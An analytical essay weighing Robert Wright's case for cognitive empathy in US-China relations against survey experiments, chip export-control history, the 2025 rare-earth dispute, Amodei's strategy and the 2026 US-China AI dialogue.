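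It is also hard to establish who misread whom. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) quotes the political scientist Janice Gross Stein's warning that even in hindsight "assessment of accuracy is often not obvious." And some conflicts don't depend on misreading. In *Tribalism Among Nations*, Wright (2021) cites Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of the psychology of international relations, who pointed out that an arms spiral can start even if every government sees the others clearly, because a peaceful neighbour may have a belligerent leader in ten years.

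Wright's example of the non-aligned countries is better evidence because it involves less guesswork. Officials had made a wrong prediction, and people from the countries concerned could say why. Many in Washington were surprised in 2022 when governments around the world declined to sanction Russia, and *Foreign Affairs* then asked writers from those regions to explain. The Brazilian scholar Matias Spektor pointed out that 35 of the 50 countries Freedom House classed as dictatorships had received American military aid in 2021, so talk of a struggle between democracy and autocracy sounded hypocritical.

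### Trade and political liberty in China

China's record since 2006 counts against Wright's prediction that year that economic liberty would strongly encourage political liberty. China has become much richer and a far larger trading power, but its politics have become more closed. In 2018 its legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay on, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national-security law on Hong Kong that shut down most organised opposition there.

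Two decades is long enough to count against a strong tendency, but Wright was looking decades ahead, and nobody can observe how China would have developed if the world had refused to trade with it. Chinese society has changed more than the state. In a study that Abbe cites, American and British students overestimated how collectivist Chinese students were, because young Chinese had become more individualistic over time.

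One can still argue for engagement without promising that it will bring democracy. *Endogenous Preferences, Credible Signaling, and the Security Dilemma* (2025) presents a formal model in which one state's behaviour can change what another state wants. A well-meaning government then has a reason to start cooperating, and even to continue after an unfriendly response, in the hope of changing the other state's preferences. It is hard to know when to give up, since the same hope could excuse patience with a government that will never change. In the model, two well-meaning states can also end up in conflict.

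### Attribution error

Wright thinks much of the damage comes from attribution error, the bias of blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances explain. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Robert Wright on using cognitive empathy to save the world*, he gave the example of a customer who is rude to a shop clerk. An onlooker decides the customer is a jerk, when he may just have had terrible news about his family.

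Wright added that people make this mistake selectively. When a friend behaves badly they blame circumstances, but when an enemy does they blame character. They credit a friend's good behaviour to character and an enemy's to circumstances. So once people see a government as an adversary, they take its military exercises as proof of aggression and its concessions as tricks. He quoted *The Sleepwalkers*, a history of the First World War, which describes a Europe where each power thought its own intentions were defensive and its opponent's were aggressive.

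Psychologists have found the basic error many times among Americans. In experiments Abbe reviews, people who knew a speaker had been paid to argue for a position still assumed the speaker believed it. East Asians tend to give more weight to the situation. Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared news coverage of murders and found that American reports focused on the killer's personality and attitudes, while Chinese reports focused on the context. But the cultural contrast may be weaker than it once seemed, because a recent comparison of Americans and Chinese on twelve cognitive tasks found very few differences.

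The selective version matters more for foreign policy, and it has support too. In another study Abbe describes, American adults said they wanted less military activity in the South China Sea, but generally thought Chinese citizens wanted to escalate. Americans who felt more similar to Chinese people were more likely to think Chinese people shared their peaceful preferences.

### The experiments in China and the United States

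Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested the bias and the remedy. They ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics in 2016 and published the results in *World Politics* in 2024. The scenarios described conflicts in the South China Sea and Hawaii. The researchers asked some respondents to consider how the other side saw things before saying what their own country should do.

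Abbe reports that both publics showed the bias, attributing their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. Chinese respondents thought far worse of American intentions than Americans did of Chinese intentions. Perspective-taking made Americans more willing to answer de-escalation with de-escalation, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to answer it by escalating, because they took the American step as a sign of weakness.

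One likely reason is that people who are already sure a rival is aggressive will imagine aggressive thoughts when they put themselves in its place. The Chinese habit of considering circumstances, if it exists, did not prevent this. The result is a problem for Wright's argument but doesn't refute it, because he mainly advises Americans, and American respondents moved the way he would want. But an arms agreement needs both countries, and Americans who soften their stance while their rivals harden theirs could end up worse off.

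American opinion has also changed since 2016. Abbe cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans calling China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. She suggests Americans might now respond more as the Chinese did. Opinion has since recovered a little, and 27 per cent of Americans viewed China favourably in 2026, up from 14 per cent in 2023.

Newer studies disagree about how much perspective-taking can do. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses surveys and experiments from the two countries, finds that it reduces the preference for escalation. It also finds that nationalism consistently predicts hawkish views. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, are less hopeful. They surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted people to think about four things that might calm them:

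- whether it is possible to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones
- the two countries' economic interdependence
- nuclear weapons
- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's

None of these survey prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. Wright's whole case appeals to interdependence and mutual fear, so this is evidence against the idea that pointing them out will change many minds. But a prompt is a weak treatment compared with years of trade or diplomacy.

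In the experiment closest to Wright's proposal, Casler and Groves (2023, *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*) asked nearly 5,000 Americans about a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Some first considered the view of the leader of China or India. This barely raised average support for the treaty, but it had a large effect on independents and moderate Republicans. The effect came mostly from warmer feelings toward the other country, not from strategic calculation. That is inconvenient for Wright, who distinguishes cognitive empathy from warm feelings and expects cooperation to come from the calculation.

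### Trying to understand and succeeding

None of these experiments measured whether people understood the other side correctly. Landau-Wells measured this in a survey of 839 Americans. Half rated nine kinds of harm to explain why they saw climate change or illegal immigration as a danger. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people might plausibly have given.

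Among participants who guessed about the threats before considering emotions, those who also thought the issue dangerous guessed accurately 80 per cent of the time on immigration and 86 per cent on climate. Those who did not were accurate about 60 per cent of the time on each, no better than random answers. Their wrong guesses were closer to the correct answers than random ones, so they were evidently trying, but they misunderstood the people they were imagining. Sharing the worried people's party or ideology mattered less than sharing their fear. Thinking about their emotions first didn't significantly help.

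These participants had no quarrel with the people they were imagining, and a government facing an adversary has a harder task. An American official who finds it absurd that anyone should fear the US Navy may struggle to understand why Beijing does, even if he tries hard. Abbe therefore recommends seeking out the other side's view as well as imagining it, through language training, study abroad and constant checking of assumptions. Until 2020 the US Army ran a course at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to compare how each side sees itself with how the other side sees it.

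An experiment by Alastair Iain Johnston and Quek illustrates how such information can help. In 2015, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, they asked Chinese citizens how they would judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose if the leader cited the cost of conflict to China's development or accepted UN mediation, and fell if he backed down in response to American military threats. A US president who wanted Beijing to give way quietly could learn something useful from these results without having to imagine how the Chinese public would react.

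Bargaining studies also support part of Wright's distinction between taking another's perspective and feeling for them. In a simulated arms race that Abbe describes, pairs of Canadians who both took their partner's perspective reached more peaceful outcomes and larger joint gains, while pairs who felt more for each other reached fewer peaceful outcomes. But a review of many such studies found that perspective-taking usually helped the person doing it, and benefited both sides only when they saw the task as collaborative. In an experiment in Zhejiang province, perspective-taking led Chinese students to send a partner more money under cooperative conditions and less under competitive ones. Wright hopes that understanding will turn rivals into partners, but these results suggest that it works best when they already see themselves as partners.

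Most of the people in these studies were students or ordinary citizens. Kertzer's review of 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and the public suggests that this matters less than critics suppose, because scholars have exaggerated the difference between the two. Advisers also don't reliably correct a leader's errors. In experiments Kertzer ran with other colleagues, groups were as prone to hawkish biases as individuals. His other research suggests that careful thought tends to lead to diplomacy and gut feeling to retaliation, which supports Wright's general advice to slow down and think.

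### Explaining and excusing

In its criticism of Wright, Quillette argues that realists treat states as interchangeable, when ideology, institutions, history and leaders' personalities drive what they do. Wright rejected that view in 2006, but his later explanations usually start from a ruler's circumstances. If Putin believes that Ukraine belongs to Russia, or if Xi believes that the party must control all of Chinese life, an account based on encirclement and insecurity leaves out the most important part. It may also flatter the ruler, who would rather foreigners blamed NATO. In Quillette's view, asking democracies to cooperate with such governments and stop pressing them to liberalise ends up excusing those governments.

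This is a serious objection to how Wright practises cognitive empathy, but not to cognitive empathy itself, because understanding how the world looks to a committed ideologue requires taking the ideology seriously. An observer also risks the opposite of attribution error, which is to attribute to circumstances behaviour that really comes from character or belief.

Wright told 80,000 Hours that anyone who tries to understand how the Russian, Chinese or Iranian government sees things gets called an apologist, and that "we need to get over" this. Discussing Russian troop movements near Ukraine, he said that knowing the reason "doesn't justify it." He is right that explaining an action is different from excusing it. But he often moves from explaining why a ruler did something to advising Washington to accommodate him, and that step needs its own defence.

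In AlterNet's *Trump's foreign policy was disastrously impulsive*, Gregory Foster, a professor at the National Defense University, replied to Wright's December 2020 article. He called "progressive realist" a contradiction in terms and accused Wright of caricaturing idealists. Foster argued that if officials in earlier Democratic administrations failed, it was because they had not been idealistic enough. He thought expediency and hypocrisy had dominated American policy since the Cold War, and that the country should act on principle for the good of humanity.

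Foster's defence is hard to test, because he can explain any failure by saying that officials weren't true idealists. Wright's theory has a similar weakness, since he can say that they lacked cognitive empathy. The two men agree about the hypocrisy but disagree about whether a government that lived up to its principles would do less harm. Wright answers that good intentions did much of the damage in Iraq and Syria.

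### When the rival is hostile

An accurate reading of a rival can also show that it wants more than security. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, calls such states greedy and distinguishes them from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military advantages and showing resolve, but doing the same to an insecure state may only frighten it into arming. Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* takes such spirals seriously but doubts that either the Chinese or the American government has purely defensive intentions.

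Wright's remarks on Ukraine show how easily fear and ambition can be confused. In the 2021 interview, he said Russia had apparently massed troops that spring as a warning in response to Ukrainian movements, not because it planned to attack. This was a reasonable reading of what he could see, since the troops had pulled back, but Russia invaded the following February. A frightened government and an ambitious one may both send troops to a border, and both will say they are acting in self-defence. To tell them apart, an observer has to look for behaviour that fear alone would not explain, such as demands that continue after the other side has offered real security.

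## The record of the AI contest: chip controls, AI companies and China's conduct

Wright's main evidence that Washington is driving the AI race is its chip controls, which limit exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In *Blinken’s China damage control*, Wright (2023) wrote that China naturally took the controls as "a declaration of economic war". He has since argued that they also backfire, because they push China to build its own chip industry and weaken its reasons for leaving Taiwan alone.

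### Four years of chip controls

The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022, and President Trump has both tightened and loosened them.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to weaker chips that Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, had designed to satisfy the first rules |
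| December 2024 | Added the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and more equipment |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2023 rules |
| July 2025 | Decided to let H20 sales resume |
| September 2025 | Extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones (the "50% rule") |
| October 2025 | Agreed to suspend the 50% rule for a year |
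| December 2025 | Approved sales of Nvidia's much stronger H200 |

Policy has been inconsistent. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) pointed out that the administration annoyed national-security experts by resuming H20 sales around the time it published an AI plan with the tagline "Winning the Race".

In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell traces the original policy to a bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Influential officials and technology executives believed that AGI was close and that the first country to reach it would probably win. Farrell suspects the crucial belief was that AGI could improve itself. On that view, America's lead would keep growing, and it would hardly matter if China learned to make its own chips a few years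 later.

So the people who designed the controls could accept much of what Wright says about backfiring and still defend them. Speeding up China's chip industry is a bad mistake if the contest lasts for decades, but it may be worth accepting for a decisive lead within a few years. Writing in 2025, Farrell thought this gamble on an early lead was going badly, partly because he doubted that AGI was near. That doubt is harder to sustain now, because by June 2026 AI was proving theorems that no human had managed to prove, as Wright told Rozenshtein in *Scaling Laws* (2026).

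China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made greater self-sufficiency a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan the next year. The controls gave the industry more customers, since Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia had to turn to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. This supports Wright's account of the damage but complicates his remedy, because lifting a restriction may not restore China's earlier dependence on American chips.

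Even so, China made few AI chips in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, a Pentagon policy chief under Biden, said that about 75 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power was in the United States or run by American companies. China had about 15 per cent, and its best home-made chips were 60 to 70 per cent as good as Nvidia's from 2022.

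China remains far behind the United States in computing power, but its best AI models have nearly caught up. Kahl put the gap between the two countries' best models at about six months, when a year or two earlier he would have said one or two years. The following April, Wright (2026) cited an estimate of seven months in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*.

Wright takes the success of Chinese models as evidence against the controls. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and Wright (2025) wrote in *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* that it highlighted a fundamental flaw in the controls. But DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips that were legal to export until the 2023 rules, and its founder had said that chip bans, not money, were its main problem. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*,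 Nathan Labenz noted that Chinese companies could also buy chips on the black market or rent computing power from American-owned data centres in places like Singapore. The small gap between Chinese and American models is better evidence that Chinese companies can get around the controls than that chips don't matter. Nobody knows how large the gap would be if China had been free to buy any chips it wanted.

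Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a strong case for tightening the controls. After Anthropic built Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws, McGuire argued that American cybersecurity now depended on having the largest possible lead over China. On this view, even a seven-month lead is valuable, because defenders can use a new model to repair their software before China has an equally capable one. Wright replied that two countries with powerful hacking tools can both lose, for instance if one mistakes a computer failure for the start of an attack. He is right about the danger, but it would remain even if the two countries were equally capable.

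Wright's argument about Taiwan is more original. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Wright told Labenz in 2024 that both China and the West had until recently relied on its factories. A war would almost certainly shut them down, so both sides stood to lose from one. By cutting China off from the best chips, Washington reduced what China would lose. The logic is sound, but how much the risk of war has grown is unclear. China still uses many less advanced Taiwanese chips, and Wright conceded that an invasion would bring heavy sanctions on an economy already in trouble.

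Labenz also passed on the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's observation that China's leaders would have a strong reason to destroy the factories if they believed, as many Americans do, that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate. The factories are still there, which suggests that China's leaders didn't believe this in 2024. This is a guess about what they think, but if it is right, American talk of a decisive lead is dangerous partly because Beijing might start to take it seriously.

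### The rare-earth dispute of 2025

Wright's best example of Washington misreading Beijing began with the 50% rule. About ten days after the Commerce Department issued it, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Schneider and Ottinger (2025) said in *EMERGENCY POD* that China was claiming authority over the entire AI chip supply chain, including the parts outside its borders. Trump threatened a 100% tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and each government suspended its new measure for a year.

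In *The US-China Microchip-Minerals Showdown*, Wright (2025) discussed the dispute with Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, and presented American policy as a failure of cognitive empathy. After the summit, in NonZero Newsletter's *NYT's Dangerous Distortion of the Trump-XI Summit*, he criticised the *New York Times* for suggesting that Trump had bargained away national security. He argued that the American and Chinese measures had both threatened national security, because each made it harder for the other country to obtain technology its armed forces needed. Triolo estimated that the American rule would have burdened more than 10,000 Chinese companies. He told Wright that the Commerce Department had issued it without the usual national-security review, and perhaps without Trump's approval.

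The timing supports Wright's view that China was retaliating. But Beijing had already used rare-earth licences in April 2025 to answer American tariffs. It probably didn't draft such far-reaching rules in ten days, so the Commerce Department's rule may have triggered a measure that China had ready. Triolo's account also suggests that the problem was partly carelessness, which an ordinary review might have caught even without a deeper understanding of China.

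Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, saw the negotiations differently. According to the Hoover Institution's *Trump in Asia* (2025), he asked whether Trump and his team were "getting played" on technology exports. The same events fit that suspicion, since China made a threat and Washington withdrew a rule. The suspension alone does not show whether Beijing felt reassured or learned that threats work.

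The dispute showed that each country can badly hurt the other. In CFR's *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans*, Sebastian Mallaby described the result as a balance that neither side likes. It may not be stable. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, warned in the Financial Times' *The China-US tech truce is fragile* that both governments were preparing for another round.

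### What China wants from AI

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. More recent policy puts more weight on using AI. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims for more than 90 per cent take-up of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, whom Farrell quotes, concluded that China cares far less than Silicon Valley about surpassing human intelligence and more about applying the technology it has. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reaches a similar view and notes that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations.

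In their Sinica interview, Kuo and Wright also discussed the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that a country gains most from a technology like electricity by spreading it through the whole economy, which takes decades and many trained engineers. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 1800s, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by spreading machine tools and mechanical skills more widely.

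If AI follows this pattern, being a few months ahead with a new model matters little, and much of the case for racing disappears. But Ding's examples don't include a technology that can help to improve itself, as believers in a decisive lead expect AI to do. His theory doesn't rule out all chip controls either, because using AI across an economy takes a lot of computing power. It is also unclear which country the theory favours. Ding has found China much weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them, while Kahl thinks China is best placed to win in robotics and other physical uses of AI.

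Chinese leaders also say they are worried about AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that it brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and Chinese regulators' safety framework lists loss of human control over AI as a danger. That July Beijing proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with its headquarters in Shanghai. These statements show that safety is an acceptable subject in Beijing, but not how much growth or power its leaders would give up for it. Beijing's idea of safety also includes protecting the Communist Party. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and rules in force since 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

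China's military and police use of AI is harder to reconcile with Wright's picture. In 2022 Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", and in Xinjiang the police have used a data system to pick out Uyghurs for investigation. Kahl adds that China has planted malware in American infrastructure, probably so that it could cut off electricity in a war, while rapidly expanding its nuclear forces. A government that fears the United States might do some of this to deter an attack, but that fear does much less to explain the surveillance of Uyghurs.

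Wright told Labenz that he disapproves of many of the Chinese government's policies. But he claims that China will do business with any kind of state and doesn't ask its partners to become authoritarian. He thinks Americans are projecting their own habit of remaking other countries onto China, and that sanctions on autocracies drive those countries together and make them look like a single bloc. He admitted that China's pressure on Hollywood studios over how films show its territorial claims looks like interference, though he thought there were other explanations. Kahl's worry would remain even if Wright is correct about China's motives, because countries that come to depend on Chinese models may import the party's censorship without Beijing intending it.

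### Amodei's plan to bargain from strength

Wright thinks some people in Silicon Valley bring up China mainly to avoid regulation. He makes an exception for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who he believes is sincerely committed to a struggle between democracies and autocracies.

Amodei set out his strategy in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the other benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, China and other adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same deal and no longer competing with the democracies. NonZero Newsletter's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need* quotes Amodei calling this result an "eternal 1991",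 a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

He has kept to this view. In January 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek's success made chip controls more important, and he wrote an article with Pottinger in the *Wall Street Journal*. In February 2026 he refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or, for the time being, for fully autonomous weapons. Yet Forever Wars' *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To* quotes his statement on the dispute, which he opened by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. Scientific American reported that he would not let Anthropic help in ways that made America more like those adversaries.

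Wright calls the strategy "completely bonkers", mainly because it gives China a reason to bomb American data centres or invade Taiwan before the lead becomes decisive. He also finds the offer alarmingly vague, because Amodei didn't explain what giving up competition would mean. Labenz wondered whether the Chinese government was supposed to survive the deal, and a government that can't tell has little reason to accept.

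Wright may overstate how sudden Amodei expects the change to be. He told Rozenshtein that Amodei "totally subscribes" to the idea that a lead of two or three months will become a lead of light years. Labenz, who admired much of the essay, read it as predicting faster progress without a sudden jump, because researchers would still have to run experiments. A slower change would give China less reason for a desperate attack but more time to catch up, so the democracies would have to hold their lead for longer.

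The best defence of the plan is still Labenz's point that a lead allows time for safety work. Making very powerful AI safe may require the help of AI that doesn't exist yet, so the first developer to build that AI would pause to use it for safety work, perhaps for three to six months in 2028 or 2029. A seven-month lead over China would cover such a pause. But other American companies are closer behind Anthropic than China is, so Anthropic could not safely pause unless they did too. Supporters can add that China is more likely to accept limits if it is losing. The history of arms control is mixed. The superpowers first agreed to cap their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, but the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles followed a deployment of new American ones.

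Anthropic's conduct supports Wright's belief that racing weakens caution. In the week of the Pentagon dispute, the company abandoned the core of its policy of not releasing models above certain levels of ability until it had adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Its closest competitors are American, so a treaty with China would not remove this pressure unless it also bound every American company. In a June 2026 paper, Anthropic said that the world might need to slow down or pause, and proposed to study how. Wright told The Cognitive Revolution that he welcomed the paper but could not understand why the company was only now starting to study the question.

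AI companies don't all take the same position on China. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which profits from sales to China, has called for dialogue between the US and China about models like Mythos.

In NonZero Newsletter's *The China Chip Rorschach Test*, written when Trump approved the H200 sales, Wright proposed his own bargain, in which Washington would relax its chip limits to the extent that China helps build a framework for international cooperation on AI. He too would bargain from strength, though he would ask for much less than Amodei would. Washington would have to keep some of the controls Wright criticises until China agrees, and the offer will be worth less as China's own chips improve.

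### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The truce of October 2025 covered trade in technology and minerals but set no rules for AI. In 2026 the summit in Beijing led to an agreement to begin talks on AI. The two governments' trade negotiators discussed AI again in September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported, just before Xi's state visit to Washington.

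During that visit the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to both Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement still refers to AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

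An incident channel could reduce the danger Wright described in April, that one country might mistake a computer failure for an attack. It doesn't limit what either country builds, and the published terms include no inspections. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that Trump meant to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. Xi's position sounds closer to Wright's, but Xi has not publicly offered to let foreigners check what Chinese laboratories are doing.

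Both governments still support the talks. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing described them as an "important pathway" for AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced the start of the dialogue.
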